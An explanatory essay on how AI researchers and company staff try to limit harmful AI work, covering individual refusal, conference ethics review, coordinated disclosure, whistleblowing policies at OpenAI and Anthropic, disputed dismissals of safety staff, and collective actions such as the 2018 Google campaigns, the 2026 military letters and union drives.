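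Researchers can limit what a model is able to do by leaving some data out of its training. The team that built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, left out viruses that can infect human cells. Trump and colleagues note that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, as intended. The precaution still works after the model is released, at least until someone trains it further on the missing data.

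### Refusing a project or a field

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used system for detecting objects in images. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the privacy concerns it raised. Two months later other developers published YOLOv4, a faster and more accurate successor.

Someone else quickly did the work Redmon had refused to do. He was unusually easy to replace because he had already published his code. Refusal should matter more where few people have the necessary skills, or where a replacement would need months to learn an unpublished system.

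People who raise the objection also tend to treat a probable replacement as a certain one. Suppose that the model in the earlier example, with its expected toll of 10,000 deaths, can't go ahead without the engineer or a replacement, and that the company has a 90% chance of finding a replacement. Refusing then prevents 1,000 deaths in expectation, which is a very good reason to refuse. If the chance is 99.9%, the figure drops to 10. With about forty people on the tests, 99.9% is probably closer to the truth when the company needs a signature, but not necessarily when it needs a rare specialism.

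An engineer who refuses may be replaced by someone less careful. If the engineer would have quietly run some of the missing tests, refusing could make things worse. The engineer therefore has to compare refusing with what they would do if they stayed, and people who want to keep their jobs may tend to overrate the good they would do by staying.

Some philosophers would say that calculating one person's effect misses the point. *To Post or Not to Post*, an essay on whether critics of the social network X should keep using it, draws on Christopher Kutz's work on complicity. Kutz objects to theories that hold people accountable only for the differences they make and the outcomes they control as individuals, because under such theories no one is accountable when a large group causes harm. The essay also cites the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who thought it unworthy of researchers to accept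 being mere tools and held them responsible for how employers used their results.

On this view, Redmon had a good reason to leave even if YOLOv4 was inevitable. That seems right about what he owed, but it doesn't make refusal an effective safeguard. The essay's author had written about the ethicist's dilemma and still used X until mid-2024, and says that a tenured academic can act on principle more easily than most people. Engineers who refuse an assignment make that choice alone, and their employer then decides what happens to them.

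### Ethics review at conferences

Peer review gives researchers some power over work that isn't their own. Papers in AI mostly appear at conferences, where other researchers assess them, and since 2020 several conferences have added questions about harm. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, describe three approaches:

- **Impact statement.** In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad.
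- **Checklist.** NeurIPS replaced the statement in 2021 with a list of prompts, including some about harm.
- **Code of ethics.** Authors submitting to ICLR, another large conference, had to acknowledge its code but didn't have to discuss ethics unless the paper called for it.

In each case, a reviewer who saw a problem could flag the paper. At NeurIPS in 2021, flagged papers could go to an ethics committee for further review.

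The early results were disappointing. Srikumar and colleagues cite a survey in which most researchers spent less than two hours on the 2020 statement. Other studies of that year's papers found that effort varied widely and that authors preferred to discuss benefits. Some authors described a paper's "impact" on other research but not on society. All of this evidence comes from the first year of one conference, so later formats may have worked better.

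A more basic problem is that review at submission comes late. The research is already finished, and rejecting a paper may not keep it private, because many authors post their papers online first. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, recommended that research leaders review consequences earlier and praise people who identify harmful ones. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before projects receive grant money, when they are much easier to change.

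Coverage was also uneven. As of late 2022, the top conferences in computer vision, Redmon's old field, had no such process. By 2025 the requirements at the big general conferences had become routine. NeurIPS rejected papers without review if they lacked a checklist. ICML required an impact statement, but its template supplied two sentences that authors could copy if they saw nothing in particular to highlight. Conference rules also don't apply to frontier work that companies never submit.

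### Reporting flaws in other people's models

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in someone else's system has to decide whom to tell first. The usual practice in cybersecurity is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, allows time for a repair, and then publishes.

Microsoft researchers adapted this to biology after finding in late 2023 that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of toxins that DNA suppliers' screening software missed. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers and biosecurity organisations to develop better screening. The team published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

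The Microsoft team withheld sensitive data from publication. Scientists who want it must apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and give their identity and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The arrangement includes a way to declassify material once the risk subsides. Microsoft also paid for an endowment so that access doesn't depend on its researchers staying interested.

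This worked because suppliers cooperated and could update their software. Someone who finds a flaw has far fewer options if the company ignores the report, or if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights of the flawed model.

A company may close the accounts of people who test its model without an invitation, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect people from legal action if they test its models in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that work.

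It is hard to settle who should decide what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement to their own "sole discretion", and the proposal's main condition was that companies give this up. The condition is reasonable because testers most need protection when their findings embarrass the company. But both promises are voluntary, so testers still have to read each company's terms before starting.

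### Why some limits spread

Leahy's and Redmon's decisions bound nobody else, while staged release, conference checklists and coordinated disclosure began as choices by particular people or groups and became fairly common practice. The quality of the arguments doesn't explain this difference very well, since Redmon's reasons were at least as serious as those for a checklist.

One difference is that NeurIPS and *Science* control what they publish. NeurIPS can reject a paper with no checklist, and *Science* could have refused Microsoft's terms of access. Redmon had nothing to withhold that the next developer of YOLO needed.

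Self-interest probably mattered as much. A software maker would rather hear about a flaw privately than read about it in the news, and a company that limits access to a new model also makes the model harder for rivals to copy. Adopting these practices is also much easier than leaving a field, which can end a career. The same incentives help explain why popular limits can be weak. Researchers fill in the checklist quickly, and companies write their own rules for ending a pause.

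An engineer's refusal to sign off on a model could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the company's release procedure. If the model can't launch without the engineer's signature, managers have to answer the objection or openly override it. If any of forty colleagues can sign instead, the engineer will have to persuade someone.

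## Raising a concern inside the company

An engineer who needs to persuade someone will normally start with a manager. But in this example the manager stopped the tests, so the engineer may soon look for the company's formal reporting channel.

Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports that they did so in 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involve people who first reported internally. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm done to someone for raising a concern.

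The 95% figure is high partly because so many people report internally. If both percentages described the same group, people who told their employer first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. The true ratio could be quite different, because people with successful SEC cases aren't typical whistleblowers. Some gap makes sense, though, since an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify.

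The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). This advice is reasonable for someone who has found fraud but less useful to the engineer, because only the company can restart the tests before the launch, and a regulator may have no power over a danger that breaks no law. De George's test for going public also requires people to try their superiors first, though most retaliation cases begin with internal reports.

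### One concern, step by step

AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. OpenAI first released it in October 2024, after a dispute about contracts that restricted what departing staff could say, and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in the current version, issued in January (OpenAI, 2026). Suppose the engineer's company has the same policy.

The engineer, contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company may use it. The policy's main text doesn't mention former employees, but an appendix for the European Union (EU) adds them, along with job applicants and shareholders, where EU law requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the non-profit's grading of AI companies, sets criteria under which a good policy would include such people everywhere. Former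 staff are worth including because they still know what happened and have less to fear from a manager.

What happens to the concern depends on which of two categories it belongs to:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Someone broke the law or company policy | The company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Who examines it | Investigators, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
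| What they ask | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with sufficient information? |
| Response times | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | No deadline |
| Board committee it may reach | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

The policy defines a safety concern broadly, which helps the engineer a lot. The definition includes gaps in testing and launch procedures even if nobody has broken a rule, a situation the law mostly leaves out. But safety concerns get weaker treatment than misconduct. OpenAI says its review of them is not a formal investigation, and the new deadlines, which AIWI counts as a major improvement, appear only in the section on misconduct.

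A breach of the company's own safety framework could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer's company had promised eight weeks of tests, Compliance might open an investigation or only a review. The engineer should probably report the matter as misconduct and quote the broken promise.

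OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns through ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. Someone who is uncomfortable with that, or has tried it without success, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. The service accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. But if someone reported that tests had stopped, and only three people knew, a manager could probably guess who sent the report.

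Critics of the older policy most often object to the legal team's role. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the journalist James Ball objected that OpenAI's channels ran through the same lawyers who would have to respond on the company's behalf. A company lawyer represents the company. A lawyer who learns that managers cut the tests short might get the problem fixed or might prepare to defend the decision, and the engineer has no say in which.

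The 2026 policy gives Compliance the central role, which AIWI regards as a partial fix. It's still unclear how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives. OpenAI also hasn't ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep those discussions out of court if the engineer later sued over retaliation. An outside provider could run a reporting channel instead, but only two of the eight companies graded by the Future of Life Institute scored any points for that.

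In a safety review, Compliance mainly checks how the company made its decision. An executive probably had the authority to move the launch date and knew that the tests would be shorter, so Compliance could conclude that the right people had decided and close the matter without anyone asking whether six days was enough. The engineer's best chance is to cite the requirement for sufficient information. A complaint that the executive never saw a list of the skipped tests is harder to dismiss than a complaint that the executive was wrong.

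AIWI found no way in OpenAI's policy for an engineer to appeal the outcome of a concern, and no direct route for staff to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance decides whether to send a concern to senior leadership, to an internal safety advisory group or to that committee. OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, which is fair, since the employee may be mistaken. But board members can't tell whether Compliance was right to hold back a concern if they never hear about it. California's SB 53 calls for quarterly reports to officers and directors and monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. AIWI found neither commitment in the policy, though OpenAI may do both in practice.

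Taking a concern to the board doesn't guarantee action either. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission that its image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing graphic and violent content alongside images of children. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, report that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

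The process may also be too slow. Even a 30-day update would come too late for an engineer whose model launches next week, and filing a concern doesn't pause the launch. A channel designed for safety concerns would need a fast route to someone who can delay the launch.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation and may dismiss anyone who engages in it. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who complained 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI warns, however, that employees can't necessarily enforce the promises in an internal policy in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so a company can usually dismiss them without giving a good reason.

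### Policies at other companies

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not made public. If the framework promised only testing appropriate to the risk, an engineer at Anthropic would have trouble using this policy to complain about six days of tests.

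According to AIWI, Anthropic staff can report concerns anonymously through a tool from the company NAVEX. The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. Kaplan would understand a complaint about testing much faster than a lawyer would, and might be able to act on it the same day. But the complaint could easily be about a decision that the officer had approved.

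OpenAI's Compliance team is further from launch decisions, so it is safer to report to but knows less and has to ask experts whether a concern is serious. AIWI couldn't tell whether these experts come from inside or outside the company, and inside experts may have worked on the launch.

Anthropic also committed to monitoring its reporting system and having it reviewed internally and externally. AIWI calls this a first for a frontier developer, although Anthropic did not specify what it would measure.

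The other large American developers have published much less. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had yet to release their policies, and by December there was no sign that any had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's staff can rely on Google's public Code of Conduct, which describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private, according to the company answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether it would publish its policy. Microsoft, which AIWI doesn't rate, has a public code of business conduct with reporting channels.

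A general code of conduct may work well for bribery or harassment, where investigators know what a violation looks like. It is much less clear what they would do with a complaint that a test was too short but broke no law.

### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its policy.

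The campaign rates companies on a scale that AIWI's *AI Companies* explains:

- **Level 0:** The company discloses that it has a policy, makes a general statement against retaliation and provides contact details.
- **Level 1:** The company publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects, how investigations work and how to appeal.
- **Level 2:** The company publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

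AIWI stresses that these levels measure transparency, not effectiveness, so a company with a poor public policy would rate higher than one with an excellent private policy. Publishing a policy still helps, because prospective employees can compare companies' promises and outsiders can point out gaps. AIWI also argues that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, which seems right.

No frontier developer had reached Level 2 when AIWI assessed them. Publishing statistics about whistleblowing cases is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so. Such statistics would need careful reading, because a company with very few reports might have few problems, or its staff might be afraid to report them. A 2020 study from George Washington University looked at nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and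 found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that having many reports is not a bad sign.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge. Anthropic published its policy five months after the launch, with no obvious scandal or regulator forcing it to. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and found that OpenAI's 2026 policy addressed eight of them at least partly, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. Another AI company, which AIWI declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

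### Why staff stay quiet

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. Its research also found that some employees suspected a report would achieve nothing or that the channel was a trap. One former insider said managers were automatically told who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would give worried employees a good reason to skip it.

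One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's policy counts isolating someone or singling them out as retaliation, but an employee who stops getting invitations to important meetings will find it hard to prove that this is retaliation. AIWI gives no figures for how common such expectations are, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be more worried than their colleagues.

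A survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, found a much larger number. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity, meaning company shares or rights to them.

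The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. It depends on whom the agency counted as an AI worker and how it found them, and a marketing agency benefits from a striking result. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once failed to object to an exaggerated product demonstration could count as having stayed silent. The reasons people gave are more believable than the percentage because they match what AIWI heard in its interviews.

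AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. Every question is optional. To filter out impostors, the survey includes minor questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. It was still open in late 2026, and a report will follow.

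Employees who distrust the official channel may also bypass it. AIWI (2026) counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders anonymously took AI safety concerns to journalists.

### Disputed departures

Employees also judge a channel by what happens to colleagues who object. The best-known case involves Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from training data. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

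Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. She said that if the company refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticising how Google treated women and minority staff. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

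Gebru maintains that Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. Colleagues publicly disputed that Google normally enforced the two-week rule.

Google and Gebru agree on most of the events and mainly disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Google had no obligation to accept her conditions. But she had offered to arrange a departure, which isn't quite a resignation, and Google chose to make the departure immediate. The internal review was also badly suited to a disagreement about research, since Gebru didn't know who her critics were and couldn't answer them. If Google had given her written objections and a way to appeal, the dispute might have stayed an ordinary argument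 about missing citations.

More recently, Ryan Beiermeister, who ran the OpenAI product policy team that writes rules for how people may use the company's products, raised two concerns with colleagues. She opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations, and she said OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content weren't strong enough. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

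OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company denied that her departure was related to any issue she had raised, and told reporters that she had made valuable contributions. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch.

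The timing is little help in determining OpenAI's motive. Objecting to launches is part of a policy chief's job, so almost any dismissal would have followed an objection. But a company that wanted to punish an objector would have a strong incentive to give another reason. Evidence that might settle the question, such as the original complaint and the findings of whoever investigated it, isn't public.

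In October 2026 OpenAI defended three more dismissals, those of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

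OpenAI gave a very different account in its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to argue about the details in public. The researchers responded to some of the rumours in an open letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they claimed to have coordinated their outside communications with board members and top executives.

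OpenAI's reporting policy would give limited protection here, whichever account is right. It protects reports to outside authorities, but it defines these as government bodies, and METR is a non-profit. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A researcher whose job includes talking to outside evaluators could therefore commit misconduct by telling them slightly too much, and what counts as too much may depend on unwritten working habits.

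The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That fear could arise even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer. Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand, fearing more dismissals if they didn't.

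## Organising with colleagues

Suppose the engineer tells the other testers what happened, and a dozen of them agree that six days wasn't enough. If the engineer alone refuses to sign off on the model, a manager can get another of the forty testers to sign. If twelve refuse, the manager can still do that, but the other twenty-eight will want to know why the twelve refused. If thirty refuse, there may be nobody left who understands the tests well enough to sign.

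Acting together spreads the risk of retaliation, because a company that would dismiss one troublesome employee can't easily dismiss a whole team without seriously disrupting its schedule. It also makes the threat to quit more serious. A frontier developer can replace one tester in a few weeks, but it may lose the product if thirty leave for a rival. Talking to colleagues also gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overestimates the value of acting goes ahead alone.

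OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to resign can be in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft promised a job to anyone who did, and the board gave way. Fortune (2023) credits the threatened departures with ending the crisis. Microsoft's offer mattered a lot, because it meant employees had jobs to go to. But the staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, and employees who are hard to replace won't necessarily use it for safety.

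Acting as a group doesn't always protect employees, either. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government. That is a large group to fire at once, but it was a tiny part of Google's workforce, and a group is safer when the company can't do without it.

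### Persuading and bargaining

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, who worked at the University of Cambridge, used two approaches to examine why AI researchers had won several campaigns against their employers and whether they would keep winning.

AI researchers who organise can be seen as an epistemic community, which is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want similar policies. Such experts succeed by persuading people. For example, nuclear scientists and strategists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers can also be seen as workers who bargain. Their bargaining power is their ability to impose losses on the other side if the two fail to agree, and to withstand their own losses.

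Belfield took five conditions for successful persuasion from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, and five for successful bargaining from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis:

| | Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though the novelty would fade |
| | Experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Met |
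| | The issue suits technical evidence and existing institutions | Mostly met, but nobody had data on harm from autonomous weapons |
| | Policy is at an early or technical stage | Met, though the terms of debate would harden |
| | Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Met, but doubtful for military work in future |
| Bargaining | The product makes a dispute costly | Met, since products need constant upkeep and consumers can object |
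| | The structure of bargaining favours workers | Not met, because of few unions and many non-disclosure agreements |
| | The company depends on skilled staff | Met, as it couldn't run on a skeleton crew |
| | Workers are scarce | Met, though universities were training more |
| | Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly well met |

Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. That suggests AI workers were unusually willing to leave, at least when other companies were competing to hire them.

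The analysis uses ten conditions to explain a handful of campaigns, most of them successful, so almost any victory would fit it. This makes it less useful as an explanation than as a list of things to check when circumstances change, as they have since 2020.

### The campaigns of 2018

In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university. One of its centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the researchers feared that it would develop weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves. They promised not to collaborate with any part of KAIST, which soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The signatories risked little, since KAIST didn't employ them, and the university could satisfy them with a statement.

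In March 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 of them signed a letter in April asking Google to stop. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

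In August, between those two decisions, the press revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more transparency and a say in the ethical review of projects. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, resigned over Dragonfly and later described himself in the New York Times as a conscientious objector. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Politicians and human rights groups had also attacked it, so its end can't be attributed to the staff alone.

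Two anonymous employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter warned in an email that staff protests against each dubious project couldn't be the company's only safeguard, and called the practice "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees have to discover a project before they can oppose it, and then run a new campaign every time, while the company only has to wait until the organisers tire or leave.

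Events after the Maven letter support the warning. Google steadily rebuilt its military business, according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, and later scrapped its commitment not to make AI for weapons or surveillance. Maven continued without Google. By 2026 it was using an Anthropic model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. So the letter changed what Google did for several years but didn't stop the programme.

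### The military letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI companies' models more freely, but Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By March nearly 900 people had signed, and staff of both companies had backed Anthropic in court, according to Fortune (2026).

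The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes them as writing that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A manager at Google or OpenAI who expects the other company to give in has little reason to hold out. By signing publicly, staff hoped to show each company that refusal would have support at the other.

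The signatories' effort didn't work. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, signed one with OpenAI, and later reached agreements with seven companies, including Google. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the deals allow "any lawful use". They reportedly exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto the government's decisions. This wording is fairly close to what the signatories wanted, but they have no way to enforce it.

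More than 600 Google employees had tried a stronger demand in April. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because they argued that nothing else could guarantee that the military wouldn't misuse Google's AI. The legal scholar Kate Andrias quotes their letter in a New York Times essay (Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*). The demand makes sense, because employees can't check how a customer uses a model in secret. But agreeing would have meant giving up all classified work, and Google signed the deal anyway.

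Belfield's appendix helps to explain why Maven went differently. It describes the staff, the company's managers and the government as veto players, meaning that military AI work needed the agreement of all three. Google's staff could veto what Google did in 2018, but the staff of one company can't stop the work when seven companies are willing to supply the Pentagon. Refusing had also become riskier for companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic challenged in court.

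Staff who decline to build something for the military aren't overruling the government, which remains free to buy it elsewhere and in this case did. This is a reply to people who think employees shouldn't have a veto over military work because nobody elected them. Altman made a related complaint about companies, arguing that it was "bad for society" for them to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

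### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by AI company employees appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

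The open letter by frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers this the cleverest part of the statement, because people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison later counted 1,324.

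John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A worry is common knowledge when everyone has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who thinks that only three colleagues want to slow down will probably stay quiet, even if three hundred do.

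The statement was much more popular with executives than the military letters were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A staff letter normally tells outsiders something because signing it is risky. If 3,000 people oppose their employer's contract, they must care a good deal. When the chief executive has signed too, an employee risks much less by adding their name and may even please the boss, so the signature is weaker evidence of what that employee would give up for safety. Signing rates on the first day fit this explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn for the companies' sizes:

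| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, so the chief executive's signature is not necessarily the reason for the difference. The figure for Google DeepMind is also too high, because it includes some signatories who work elsewhere in Google. Not everyone felt safe, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

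An executive's signature is useful mainly as a promise. Amodei can't easily lobby against tools for pacing AI after publicly asking for them, and staff can quote the statement if Anthropic tries. But the signatories asked Washington to act, and the statement requires nothing of the companies, which may be why the companies found it easy to endorse. In Belfield's terms, the signatories were persuading the government as experts, with their employers' support, and weren't bargaining with anyone.

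Politicians and executives went further over the following weeks. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on frontier developers to work together to pace development. Later that month Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

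The statement probably helped, but so did the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, in September. By early December there was still no agreed mechanism for slowing development.

### The Coalition and the union drives

Coxon's resignation made many colleagues wonder whether to resign too. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, used the moment to announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Staff at several companies were already meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

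The Coalition responds to the whack-a-mole problem, since an organisation can keep track of promises after a letter has dropped out of the news. In November the blogger Scott Alexander described the Coalition as already supporting interested employees and exploring ways to do more. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, which included this description, argues that staff don't need an officially recognised union. In the United States, two or more workers acting together over working conditions already have some legal protection, and many safety demands concern working conditions, such as the size of a safety team or protection for whistleblowers.

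The engineer's demand could fit this approach. A group of testers might ask for enough time and people to do their job, which sounds like an ordinary workplace complaint and would also restore the missing weeks. A demand that the company stop supplying an army is much harder to present as a workplace complaint. Alexander thinks employees could strike over such issues anyway, relying on being hard to replace where the law doesn't protect them.

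Google DeepMind's British staff have chosen a formal union. In the spring, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- a return to the commitment not to make AI for weapons or surveillance
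- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds

They also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve important products such as Gemini.

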